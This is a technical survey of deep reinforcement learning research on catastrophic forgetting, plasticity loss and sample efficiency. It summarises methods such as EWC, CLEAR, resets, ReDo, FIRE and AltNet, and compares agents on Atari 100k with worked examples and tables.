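An agent can also lose skills when it already performs tolerably everywhere. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a network that played NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The network had learned by imitating 115 billion transitions from a rule-based program, and it scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. Fine-tuning with a safeguard against forgetting raised the score to over 10,000, twice the previous best for a neural network.

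In all three cases, Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on one task and judged it only on that task. Forgetting can therefore matter even to a developer who no longer needs the agent to do the original task.

### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, tries to keep the weights that mattered for an old task near their old values. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss for the new task B:

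$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1\,(\theta_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2\,(\theta_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after training on task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$, the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how strongly the network's output on task A depends on that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward $a_i$, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more to task A.

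In the two-weight example, $F$ is the square of A's features, which gives 1 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. Training on B until the combined loss stops falling gives these results:

| Penalty strength λ | Value of A (correct: 1) | Value of B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.36 | 0 |
| Just above 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

A stronger penalty protects A but prevents the agent from learning B. No penalty strength produces weights that fit both, because EWC penalises changes to each weight separately. Raising the first weight by 0.53 and lowering the second by 1.07 would leave A unchanged and correct B, but EWC penalises both changes as if each harmed A. Using the full Fisher matrix would account for the way the changes cancel out, but the matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which means a trillion entries for a network with a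 million weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained DQN-type agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. The total stayed below 1 without elastic weight consolidation (EWC), while agents trained with it learned to play several of the games but did not match ten separate DQNs.

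The agents had other help besides the penalty. Each game had its own replay buffer and a small number of its own parameters in every layer, the network had about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN, and a separate module identified the game on the screen. The penalty still seemed to matter, because scores with and without it began to diverge when the agents returned to games that EWC had been protecting.

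Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. In one test, they limited the noise to changes that the Fisher estimate rated as harmless. This should have had no effect, but it lowered the score as much as noise that avoided only the most important weights. They conclude that the method underestimates the importance of some weights.

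### Replaying old experience

Replay keeps old data in training, so nobody has to work out which weights matter. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) first checked that forgetting occurred. Tasks can conflict even when an agent practises all of them regularly, whereas forgetting happens when it stops practising one. To distinguish the two effects, they trained agents on three tasks set in 3D mazes in three ways: with a separate network for each task, with one network on all the tasks at once, and with one network on each task in turn, repeatedly. Each task got the same total experience.

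To reduce forgetting, CLEAR draws half of each training batch from new experience and half from replay. Older policies chose the replayed actions, so CLEAR reweights them by how likely the current policy would be to choose them. For replayed states, it also penalises changes in the value estimates and the KL divergence between the old and current action probabilities. Keeping a policy close to stored behaviour in this way is a form of behavioural cloning.

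| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| Tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Tasks in turn, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| Tasks in turn, CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| Tasks in turn, replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

These scores are averages over the whole of training, including periods when the agent was training on another task. One network trained on all three tasks at once did slightly better than separate networks, so the tasks did not conflict and the network was large enough. Training on the tasks one after another cut the scores by around 40%, and CLEAR recovered most of the loss.

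CLEAR's main drawback is the memory it needs, since its buffer normally held up to half of all the frames the agent had seen. In a run of 900 million frames, however, storing a random sample of 5 million worked almost as well, with only slightly more forgetting. When the agent learned from replay alone, the later a new task appeared, the smaller its share of the buffer and the worse the agent learned it. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did much better than EWC and did not need information about when one game ended and the next began. Rolnick and colleagues warn that preserving old behaviour could do harm if the available actions change, since the agent would then imitate actions that no longer make sense.

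Which states the agent rehearses also matters. Wołczyk and colleagues compared two ways of keeping a fine-tuned policy close to the pre-trained one. Behavioural cloning applied the constraint to stored states from pre-training, and "kickstarting" applied it to the states the agent was currently visiting. Kickstarting worked best for NetHack's overall score, because the pre-trained policy was already reasonable from the first level. It failed completely in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on the robot arm, where it made the agent copy the pre-trained policy in early states which that policy had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning left the agent free to learn in those early states while it rehearsed the later stages, and the robot arm completed all four stages of its task in 80% of episodes.

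NetHack also has a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon that gives no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. Cloning preserved the agent's ability to solve it, but kickstarting was less effective because early episodes never reached the puzzle. Wołczyk and colleagues add that any of these methods can hinder an agent if the pre-trained policy is poor, and that nobody yet has a good way to tell which behaviours the agent should forget.

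### Separate modules and transfer between tasks

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to stop changing the old weights. Progressive networks, for example, freeze the part of the network that learned each task and add a new part for the next one. In the two-weight example, this would give B its own pair of weights, so A would stay at 1.0 whatever happens to B. However, the network grows with every task, and the agent has to select the right part for each one. A new part also has to learn its task from scratch unless it can use what the old parts learned.

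The last point matters because an agent that never forgets may still be slow to learn. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, argue that research had concentrated too much on forgetting, and built a benchmark that also measures how much old tasks help with new ones. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as closing a window or pulling out a peg, and then goes through the same ten again. It trains on each for a million steps with SAC. All tasks share most of one network, but each has its own output layer. The benchmark measures forgetting at the end of the whole sequence. Forward transfer for task $i$ is

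$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_i^b}{1 - \text{AUC}_i^b}$$

where $\text{AUC}_i$ is the average success rate while the agent trains on the task as part of the sequence, and $\text{AUC}_i^b$ is the same average for an agent that starts from scratch. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, forward transfer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative number means that earlier training slowed the agent down.

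To measure possible transfer, the researchers trained agents on one task and fine-tuned them on another, for every pair of the ten tasks. An agent that could always build on the most helpful earlier task would average a transfer score of 0.46 over the sequence of 20 tasks, and one that combined several earlier tasks could do better. Existing methods struggled to beat simple baselines on transfer. Many prevented forgetting fairly well by restricting changes to the network, but this also made new tasks harder to learn. The last two columns of the EWC table show this conflict.

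Transfer was sometimes small even when the second task was identical to the first. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this was mainly because they emptied the replay buffer between tasks, so the agent kept its weights but lost its data. The benchmark's observations are also limited to 12 numbers, which do not identify the robot's current task. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) reports that a later version corrected faults in the original tasks' reward functions. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) offers a newer suite with richer sensors. In it, a wheeled robot with a camera and lidar follows lines and pushes objects, and a seven-jointed arm reaches for goals.

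### Parking a car in four ways

Two recent studies of simulated parking show that forgetting is still a problem for standard algorithms, even when the tasks are closely related. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO agent to park in spaces perpendicular to the road, then at 25°, then at 50° and finally parallel to it, with 500,000 steps on each task. The agent mastered the first three in turn, but its success rate on each fell sharply as soon as it moved to the next. EWC reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it.

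They then looked at which weights EWC rated as important. Agents trained on only one type of parking relied on different first-layer weights depending on the type. In the agent that learned all four types in sequence, the important weights overlapped heavily and resembled those for perpendicular parking. The agent may have reused features that suited every task, or kept the first features it learned even where they fitted poorly. Nolle and colleagues favour the second explanation because the agent learned none of the four tasks when it began with parallel parking. That failure is closer to plasticity loss than to forgetting, since the agent had trouble learning the later tasks at all.

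A follow-up paper, *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026), compared PPO with SAC and with Drama, an agent that learns a world model and trains a PPO policy inside it. PPO and Drama forgot perpendicular parking as soon as training moved to the 25° spaces. SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million.

SAC's replay buffer probably explains the delay. It held the most recent million steps, so it still contained all the perpendicular parking data at step 1 million, half of it at 1.25 million and none by 1.5 million. SAC began to forget at about 1.25 million steps. Varying the buffer's size would test this explanation directly. In a separate experiment, the agents practised a randomly chosen type of parking in each episode, and all three algorithms did about as well on each task as agents trained on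 that task alone. Their networks could therefore represent all four skills, as the two-weight example could represent both values.

The follow-up also measured how much EWC helped PPO, using backward transfer, the average change in success rate on the first three tasks between the end of training on each and the end of the whole sequence. Backward transfer was −0.904 without EWC, an average loss of about 90 percentage points, and −0.764 with the best EWC setting. Increasing the penalty tenfold, from 1 to 10, did not reduce forgetting further, but it halved a measure of how much earlier training helped on tasks the agent had not yet practised, from 0.062 to 0.031.

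EWC performed much worse here than in Kirkpatrick's experiments, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the parking agent had none of the Atari agents' extra aids and did not return to earlier tasks. Nolle and colleagues conclude that off-policy algorithms are a better starting point for changing environments, but they tested only one algorithm of each type, in one simulator, with three to five runs each.

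### Whether similar tasks cause less forgetting

Learning to park at one angle erased the ability to park at another, even though the two tasks, parking at 25° and at 90°, seem very similar. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) tried to measure how forgetting depends on the difference between tasks. The agent learned to cross a network of paths from west to east, trained on a slightly altered network, and then returned to the original. In 100 trials for each of three network sizes, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity by itself.

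In the two smaller networks, average forgetting was higher for very similar and very different tasks than for those in between. Some studies of supervised neural networks had instead found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. But Graham's results varied greatly between trials, and there were few examples at either extreme.

The design also limits what the thesis can show about deep reinforcement learning. The agent stored its values in a table, so each update changed only one entry and could not interfere with other states through shared weights. It forgot because the same entry needed different values in the two networks, a conflict between tasks in Rolnick's sense. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps to the goal, so an agent that found a shorter route after the second task would count as having forgotten.

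### Reusing a world model

Drama, an agent that learns a world model, also forgot earlier parking tasks. The four tasks differ in where the car should go but not in how it moves, so a model of the car's motion should remain useful throughout. Nolle and colleagues suggest that Drama forgot because the policy trained inside the model was specific to each task.

The world model itself may not carry over either. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this in a grid of four rooms with the same rules of movement. They trained world models in one room, froze them and measured how well they predicted the next observation in the other three. Because the models were frozen, forgetting could not affect the results.

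The results depended heavily on the form of the model's observations. When the model received the agent's position and direction, its prediction errors rose in the new rooms, especially at positions far outside its training range. Its predictions were much more stable when it received the distances to nearby obstacles instead, and a combination of the two fell in between. A step forward has the same effect in every room, but the coordinates are different each time.

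Mesbah and Wu describe the distance-based version as an optimistic case, since it hardly changes when a room is moved. They also measured how accurate the predictions were, not how well an agent performed when using them. Still, their result means that perfectly preserving a world model would not be enough to make it reusable. If the model has learned the rules of movement in terms of one room's coordinates, an agent will have to relearn them in the next room even if it has forgotten nothing.

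## Measurements of networks that stop learning

Poor performance late in training can come from forgetting or from plasticity loss. Plasticity loss was the more likely problem for the agent that began with parallel parking.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured networks' ability to keep learning separately from forgetting, using a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learns to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, and is then tested on new examples of both. It never returns to an old pair, so forgetting cannot lower its score, and later pairs are no harder than earlier ones. Networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

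PPO agents that controlled a simulated ant-like robot declined too. Dohare and colleagues changed the floor's friction every two million steps, so the robot had to adjust its walk. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. When the friction stayed constant, its reward still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. A falling score is weaker evidence here than in the image tasks that the network has stopped learning, because an agent that behaves badly also collects less useful data.

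### A direct measure of plasticity

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity separately from the agent's score. They give the network an artificial task, called a probe, and train it on the probe for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the initial loss that this training removes:

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{end}}}{L_{\text{start}}}$$

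Suppose a fresh network reduces its loss from 0.50 to 0.10. Its plasticity is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. If, after a million steps of reinforcement learning, the same network can only reduce its loss from 0.50 to 0.40, its plasticity has fallen to 0.2.

Bordne and Biedenkapp make the probe's targets by shifting each of the network's current outputs by the sine of a random angle. The average squared shift is 0.5, so the loss starts near 0.5 whatever the network has learned. In an earlier version from 2023, Lyle and colleagues centred the targets on the network's average output. A critic with widely varying estimates then starts with a much larger loss than a fresh one, which makes the two hard to compare.

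$P$ measures only how well a network can fit the probe's data, so a network with a high $P$ could still generalise badly from what it learns next.

### Signs inside the network

Running a probe takes extra training, so researchers often look for indirect signs of plasticity loss, such as the number of inactive neurons. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) divide each neuron's average activation by the average for its layer, and call the neuron dormant if the result is at or below a threshold. For example, if a layer has four neurons with average activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the layer's average is 1.0, so only the last neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

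Another sign is low feature rank, meaning a layer produces few independent patterns. If 500 neurons all rise and fall together, they give the next layer no more information than one neuron would. A third sign is that the weights keep growing, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally less. The failing PPO networks on the ant task showed all three.

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily as DQN trained on Atari games, and rose faster at higher replay ratios. To find the cause, they trained an image classifier and shuffled its labels from time to time. The number of dormant neurons jumped at each shuffle, but fell over time if the labels stayed fixed. DQN also accumulated dormant neurons when it learned from a fixed set of game data, but not when its targets were fixed too. The main cause therefore seems to be the changing targets of temporal-difference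 learning.

They also tested plasticity almost directly, by training a DQN network with many dormant neurons to copy the outputs of a better agent. Its performance got worse during this training, while a fresh network kept improving. But the two networks differed in their whole training history, so the dormant neurons may not have been the cause.

Other evidence suggests that a network can learn with most of its neurons dormant. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC agents with unusually wide critics on simulated robots. In the HalfCheetah running task, at a replay ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the critic's neurons were dormant and its feature rank had fallen sharply. The agents' returns still rose throughout 60,000 steps. Periodically resetting the critic raised returns further in all six paired comparisons, so the critics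 that were not reset probably learned less well than they could have. A run that continued to 200,000 steps ended with less than half of its best return.

Small weights don't reliably show that a network can still learn, either. Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights helped PPO on the ant task, but made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and Castro da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, conclude that none of the proposed signs consistently explains plasticity loss. They cite work by Lyle and colleagues showing that, for any of these signs, one can construct cases where its correlation with plasticity disappears or reverses.

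### Reviving unused neurons

A stronger test is to reactivate dormant neurons and see whether the agent improves. ReDo, a method from Sokar and colleagues, periodically gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This hardly changes the network's output but lets the neuron learn again. Across 17 Atari games, at four times DQN's usual replay ratio, ReDo did better than periodically resetting one layer or penalizing large weights. Performance collapsed when the researchers recycled random neurons or the most active ones instead, so fresh random weights alone do not explain the benefit.

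Making the network's layers two or four times as wide left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same and improved scores only slightly.

Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which also recycles neurons, but only a tiny fraction of the least-used ones at each step. It kept performance high across thousands of image tasks. On the ant task it worked best with a small penalty on large weights, because without one it was very sensitive to its settings. In their experiments, the Adam optimiser, dropout and normalisation, all standard tools of deep learning, made plasticity loss worse.

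### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents tend to overfit their earliest experiences in a way that damages later learning, which they call the primacy bias. To demonstrate it, they let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions in a task where a four-legged robot has to run, updated its networks 100,000 times on those transitions, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

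They then asked whether such agents fail because they collect bad data. An agent trained at a replay ratio of 9 performed poorly, so they gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent of the same design. The fresh agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough, but the first agent's networks could not use it.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They reset only the last layer of SPR, an Atari agent, every 20,000 steps. For SAC, they reset every layer every 200,000 steps. DrQ, a related agent that works from images, lost the last three of its seven layers at the same interval. The table gives interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results:

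| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | 569 | 762 |

These are gains of 26% to 34%, although the uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap. Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, and they more than doubled SAC's performance at a ratio of 32.

Performance drops after every reset. The agent usually recovers quickly because it can relearn from its buffer, and in one running task recovery took only a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance badly. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that even brief collapses may be undesirable, and that developers have to choose how often to reset.

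### Early data and later generalisation

The harm from early training does not always show in the training score. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through the data, which they altered for the first 1,000. One version began with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest, much as an agent sees more of its environment as it improves. Two others began with incorrect labels and gradually replaced them with correct ones, to imitate an unreliable critic.

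All the classifiers then trained on the full, correct data for another 1,500 passes. They ended with almost the same training accuracy as a classifier that had used correct data throughout, but their accuracy on new pictures was significantly lower and did not recover. A measure such as $P$, which depends only on how well the network fits its training data, could miss this kind of damage.

Igl and colleagues proposed a remedy for use in reinforcement learning, called ITER, which periodically trains a fresh network to reproduce the current network's policy and values, then continues with the fresh one. The fresh network learns from a policy that is already fairly good, so it does not go through the same early changes as the old one. ITER improved PPO's average score on unseen levels in six Procgen games. In Climber, one of these games, the score rose on unseen levels but not on training levels.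 This supports the idea that the fresh network had learned features that generalise better, and it links plasticity research to the generalisation gap.

### Diverging value estimates

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the primacy-bias experiment and explained the result differently. They collected 1,000 transitions in a simple task in which a robot finger spins an object, then made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates before resuming normal training. During the updates, the critic's estimates became extremely large even for the states and actions in the buffer, whereas a network that had merely overfitted would have been accurate on that data. The agents could still learn afterwards, but those given more initial updates took longer to start.

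The proposed explanation is that the critic overestimates the value of actions the agent has never tried. SAC's target for a transition includes the critic's estimate for the policy's next action, which may not be in the buffer. If that estimate is too high, the target rises, the critic moves towards it, and later targets rise too. Adam's momentum accelerates this growth. Hussing and colleagues tested part of this explanation by penalising the policy for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer. The estimates still grew, but much less.

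Their remedy changes one line of the critic. The last layer computes the value from a list of features, and they first divide those features by their overall length:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2}$$

Dividing the features (3, 4) by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the earlier layers produce (300, 400) instead, the result is still (0.6, 0.8), so growth in those layers cannot inflate the value, and only the last layer sets its scale. With this change, the agent learned as soon as normal training resumed, even after 100,000 initial updates.

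On a set of 15 robot-control tasks, the modified agent at a replay ratio of 8 matched the average score of ordinary SAC with resets at a ratio of 32. On a simulated dog, which is hard to control, SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour. Resets can help only if the agent learns something useful between them. The modified agent performed well on the dog with one update per step.

At a replay ratio of 32, adding full resets to the modified agent gave the best average results, so resets must correct something besides divergence. Hussing and colleagues suggest poor exploration and failures in the policy network as possibilities.

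### Testing the two explanations

Some of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. For instance, when Nikishin gave a failing agent's buffer to a new agent, the new network had neither overfitted to early data nor acquired inflated value estimates, so both explanations predict that it would learn. But diverging values cannot explain every case of plasticity loss, because the image classifiers in Dohare's and Igl's experiments have no value estimates.

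Bordne and Biedenkapp tested the explanations by adding random noise to a SAC agent's observations or actions. The noise should average out over a long run, but an agent that gives too much weight to its early data would keep learning from early errors. Methods that preserve plasticity should then help more as the noise increases. They trained agents on three simulated walking and running tasks for a million steps, at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8. Some agents had resets every 200,000 steps, some had layer normalisation (which rescales the activations in each layer to a common range), some had both and some had neither.

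With the three tasks combined, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as predicted. Resets also helped when actions were noisy, but their advantage did not grow with the noise. Plasticity fell most early in training, which fits the primacy bias, but early divergence would produce the same pattern.

The individual tasks gave different answers:

- When a four-legged robot had to run, most agents that failed to improve on random behaviour had suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity. With heavy observation noise and no remedy, the value estimates also diverged dramatically.
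- When a humanoid had to walk, agents often failed with only mild plasticity loss, and their value estimates did not grow in a comparable way.
- In the easiest task, where a two-legged robot had to run, noise left the networks more plastic on average, and the more plastic agents scored slightly lower.

Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that divergence is the more dangerous failure, while plasticity loss and overfitting to early data tend to cause gradual declines. The humanoid results show that neither explains every failure. The study used five runs per setting and did not directly test whether agents gave early samples too much weight.

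Bu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that divergence and dormant neurons are separate problems. They monitored two tasks, Walker2d and Ant, in which some runs diverged within 80,000 steps and others with the same settings did not. The only difference was the random seed. They then checked which measurements at step 15,000 could predict the runs that would diverge. In the table, 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is a perfect ranking:

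| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in feature rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant neurons | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The number of dormant neurons did not help predict divergence. On Walker2d, falling rank predicted divergence about as well as growing values did, and the two usually appeared together, so this experiment does not distinguish between them.

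These results come from critics with 2,048-neuron layers and no normalisation, a design Bu and colleagues chose because it often diverges. With standard 256-neuron layers and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged within 40,000 steps, even at a replay ratio of 16. In the forecasting experiment, none of the Ant agents achieved a positive return, so the near-perfect forecast was for agents that had not learned the task.

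### The costs of normalisation

Layer normalisation stopped the divergence on Walker2d. In 32 pairs of runs, the critic diverged 17 times without it and never with it. But among the 15 pairs in which neither critic diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without. A stable critic therefore doesn't guarantee a high return, at least over a training run this short.

In the noise study, layer normalisation also prevented divergence but allowed some loss of plasticity. Combining it with resets did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise, and plasticity kept falling slowly after each reset. The combination did better than resets alone when actions were noisy. Dohare found that normalisation worsened plasticity loss, but on different tasks, so the effect probably depends on which problem an agent has.

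### Resets that preserve more of the agent

A full reset discards everything in the network, including features that would still be useful. In *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), the reset instead looks for new weights that are as close as possible to the old ones but have the even scaling of a good starting point. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the solution is

$$\widetilde{W} = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

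If $W$ scales signals by 3 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, $\widetilde{W}$ keeps both directions but scales signals by 1 in each. Han and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, moving $W$ towards $\widetilde{W}$ limits the number of dormant neurons and keeps feature rank high. A fast approximation adds less than 1% to training time.

Researchers applied FIRE once, halfway through training, to DQN on three Atari games and SAC on three humanoid tasks. Every method in the comparison started from the same saved network and replay buffer. On all three Atari games, FIRE beat an older method that shrinks the weights and adds noise. It also beat a full reset in one game, Asterix, and was competitive with it elsewhere. The researchers chose these Atari games because earlier work had found severe plasticity loss in them, so the gains may be smaller in other games. FIRE assumes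 the agent still has its old data. In separate tests on image classification, methods that reset individual neurons, including ReDo and continual backpropagation, performed poorly.

AltNet deals with the drop in performance after a reset. It keeps two networks, one that controls the agent and one that only learns from the shared replay buffer. At fixed intervals, AltNet fully resets the network in control and the two networks swap roles. The reset network then has time to learn before it controls the agent again.

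Maheshwari and colleagues tested AltNet with SAC on four simulated robots at replay ratios of 1 and 4. Averaged over all of training, AltNet's return was about 38% higher than that of SAC and 12% higher than that of SAC with ordinary resets. On the cheetah robot at a replay ratio of 1, ordinary resets lowered the average return from 616 to 530, while AltNet raised it to 658. AltNet also nearly doubled PPO's return on an ant robot over 10 million steps. PPO has no replay buffer, so the second network learned from the same fresh experience as the first.

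AltNet has to train two networks, but the results hardly changed when Maheshwari and colleagues shrank both so that together they had as many parameters as one SAC agent. It also needs a large replay buffer, as performance fell noticeably when they cut the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000. Performance also declined when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, although the agent had made most of its progress by then.

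## Learning curves: how much experience agents need and what it costs to use less

Resets help most when an agent makes many updates on little data. Developers train agents this way, despite the risk of damaging the network, because standard agents need so much experience. Learning curves show how much experience an agent needs by plotting its score against the number of steps it has taken in the environment.

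### Thirty-nine days or two hours of play

The usual training budget for an Atari agent is 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, a person would have to play for about 39 days without a break to see that many. Researchers still use this budget. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, reports five runs of 200 million frames for each game.

The Atari 100k benchmark, which Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2020, allows one five-hundredth of that. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames per game, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play.

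Agents can need just as much experience outside games. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes using camera images. At ten actions a second, a single robot would take about 116 days to collect that many.

To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers rescale each score so that random play gets 0 and a reference human player gets 1:

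$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores, and *NASDAQ* (2026) lists the scores of DreamerV3, a well-known agent that learns a world model, after 100,000 steps. Four of the games show how much the choice of average matters:

| Game | Random | Human | DreamerV3 | Human-normalised |
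|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 398 | 0.52 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 6.83 |

The mean of the last column is 1.94, almost twice the human level, although the agent did worse than the human player in three of the four games. The median is 0.40. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean because a single extreme score, like the one in Boxing, hardly affects it.

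### What each method reuses or predicts

An agent can learn more from the same experience by training on it repeatedly, learning to predict something besides reward, or building a model that generates more experience.

SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, takes the last approach. It learns to predict how the game will continue after each action and trains the policy on those predictions.

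SPR (self-predictive representations) gives a DQN-type agent the additional task of predicting its network's own internal description of future states. It doesn't generate any experience. In the coin game, an ordinary agent learns little from a jump that earns nothing until value has spread back from the coin, but an agent with SPR immediately learns what jumping does.

BBF keeps SPR's prediction task and adds the high replay ratio and periodic resets mentioned earlier. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, list its other components, which include a much larger network of about 39 million parameters, a penalty on large weights, and targets that span a varying number of future steps. The larger network does not help without such measures.

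EfficientZero V2 learns a model and uses it to plan before each move:

1. One network compresses the screen into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. Another predicts the next latent state and the reward for any action.
2. The agent picks several candidate actions. Some come from its policy and some from a flatter distribution, so that it also considers actions the policy currently thinks unlikely.
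3. It simulates what would follow from each candidate, gradually drops the weaker ones, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.
4. It trains the policy to imitate the outcome of this search, so the next search starts from better candidates.

Planning also helps an agent learn from old data. A stored transition may come from a much worse policy, so the rewards that followed it are a poor guide to what the agent could get now. EfficientZero V2 therefore searches again from the stored state with its current model and policy, and uses the result as the training target. With budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 interactions, it did better than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks.

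The Dreamer agents also predict latent states, but they train their policies on those predictions. DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences of 15 predicted steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that 15 steps may be too many, because each prediction builds on the errors of the last.

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without taking any steps in the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on recorded play and then trained the policy inside that model. It was the first agent to learn from recorded data alone how to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. By the usual definition, no agent can be more sample-efficient, but Dreamer 4 relied on recordings of others playing the game. Most of what the model learned came from videos without recorded actions,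 which are much easier to collect than an agent's own experience.

World models still make basic mistakes. Many recent ones divide the screen into patches, represent each patch by a token, and generate every token of the next screen from scratch, so creatures can vanish or appear twice. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a matching step that, for each position, either copies a token from the previous screen or generates a new one. In Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, this raised the share of next screens that the model predicted perfectly from 47% to 51%.

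Their agent earned 72.5% of the maximum return in Craftax-classic after a million steps, compared with 65.0% for human experts. But the experts unlocked a wider range of achievements, scoring 50.5% on a measure that rewards variety, compared with the agent's 35.6%.

### The best scores and how far to trust them

In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100k. Two papers from 2026 give interquartile means for newer agents, one by Kim and colleagues and the other by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*:

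| Agent | Main idea | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Practice in a learned model | 0.49 |
| DIAMOND | The same, with a model that generates detailed images | 0.64 |
| Simulus | The same, with a model that predicts tokens | 0.99 |
| BBF | Heavy reuse of real transitions | 1.05 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | Reuse with several measures to stabilise it | 1.07 |
| Simulus with token matching | Copying tokens between screens | 1.09 |

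The best agents therefore play at about the reference human's level after less than two hours of experience, when only the middle half of the results is counted. In Chen's comparison, Chen's agent beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games and BBF beat it in 12.

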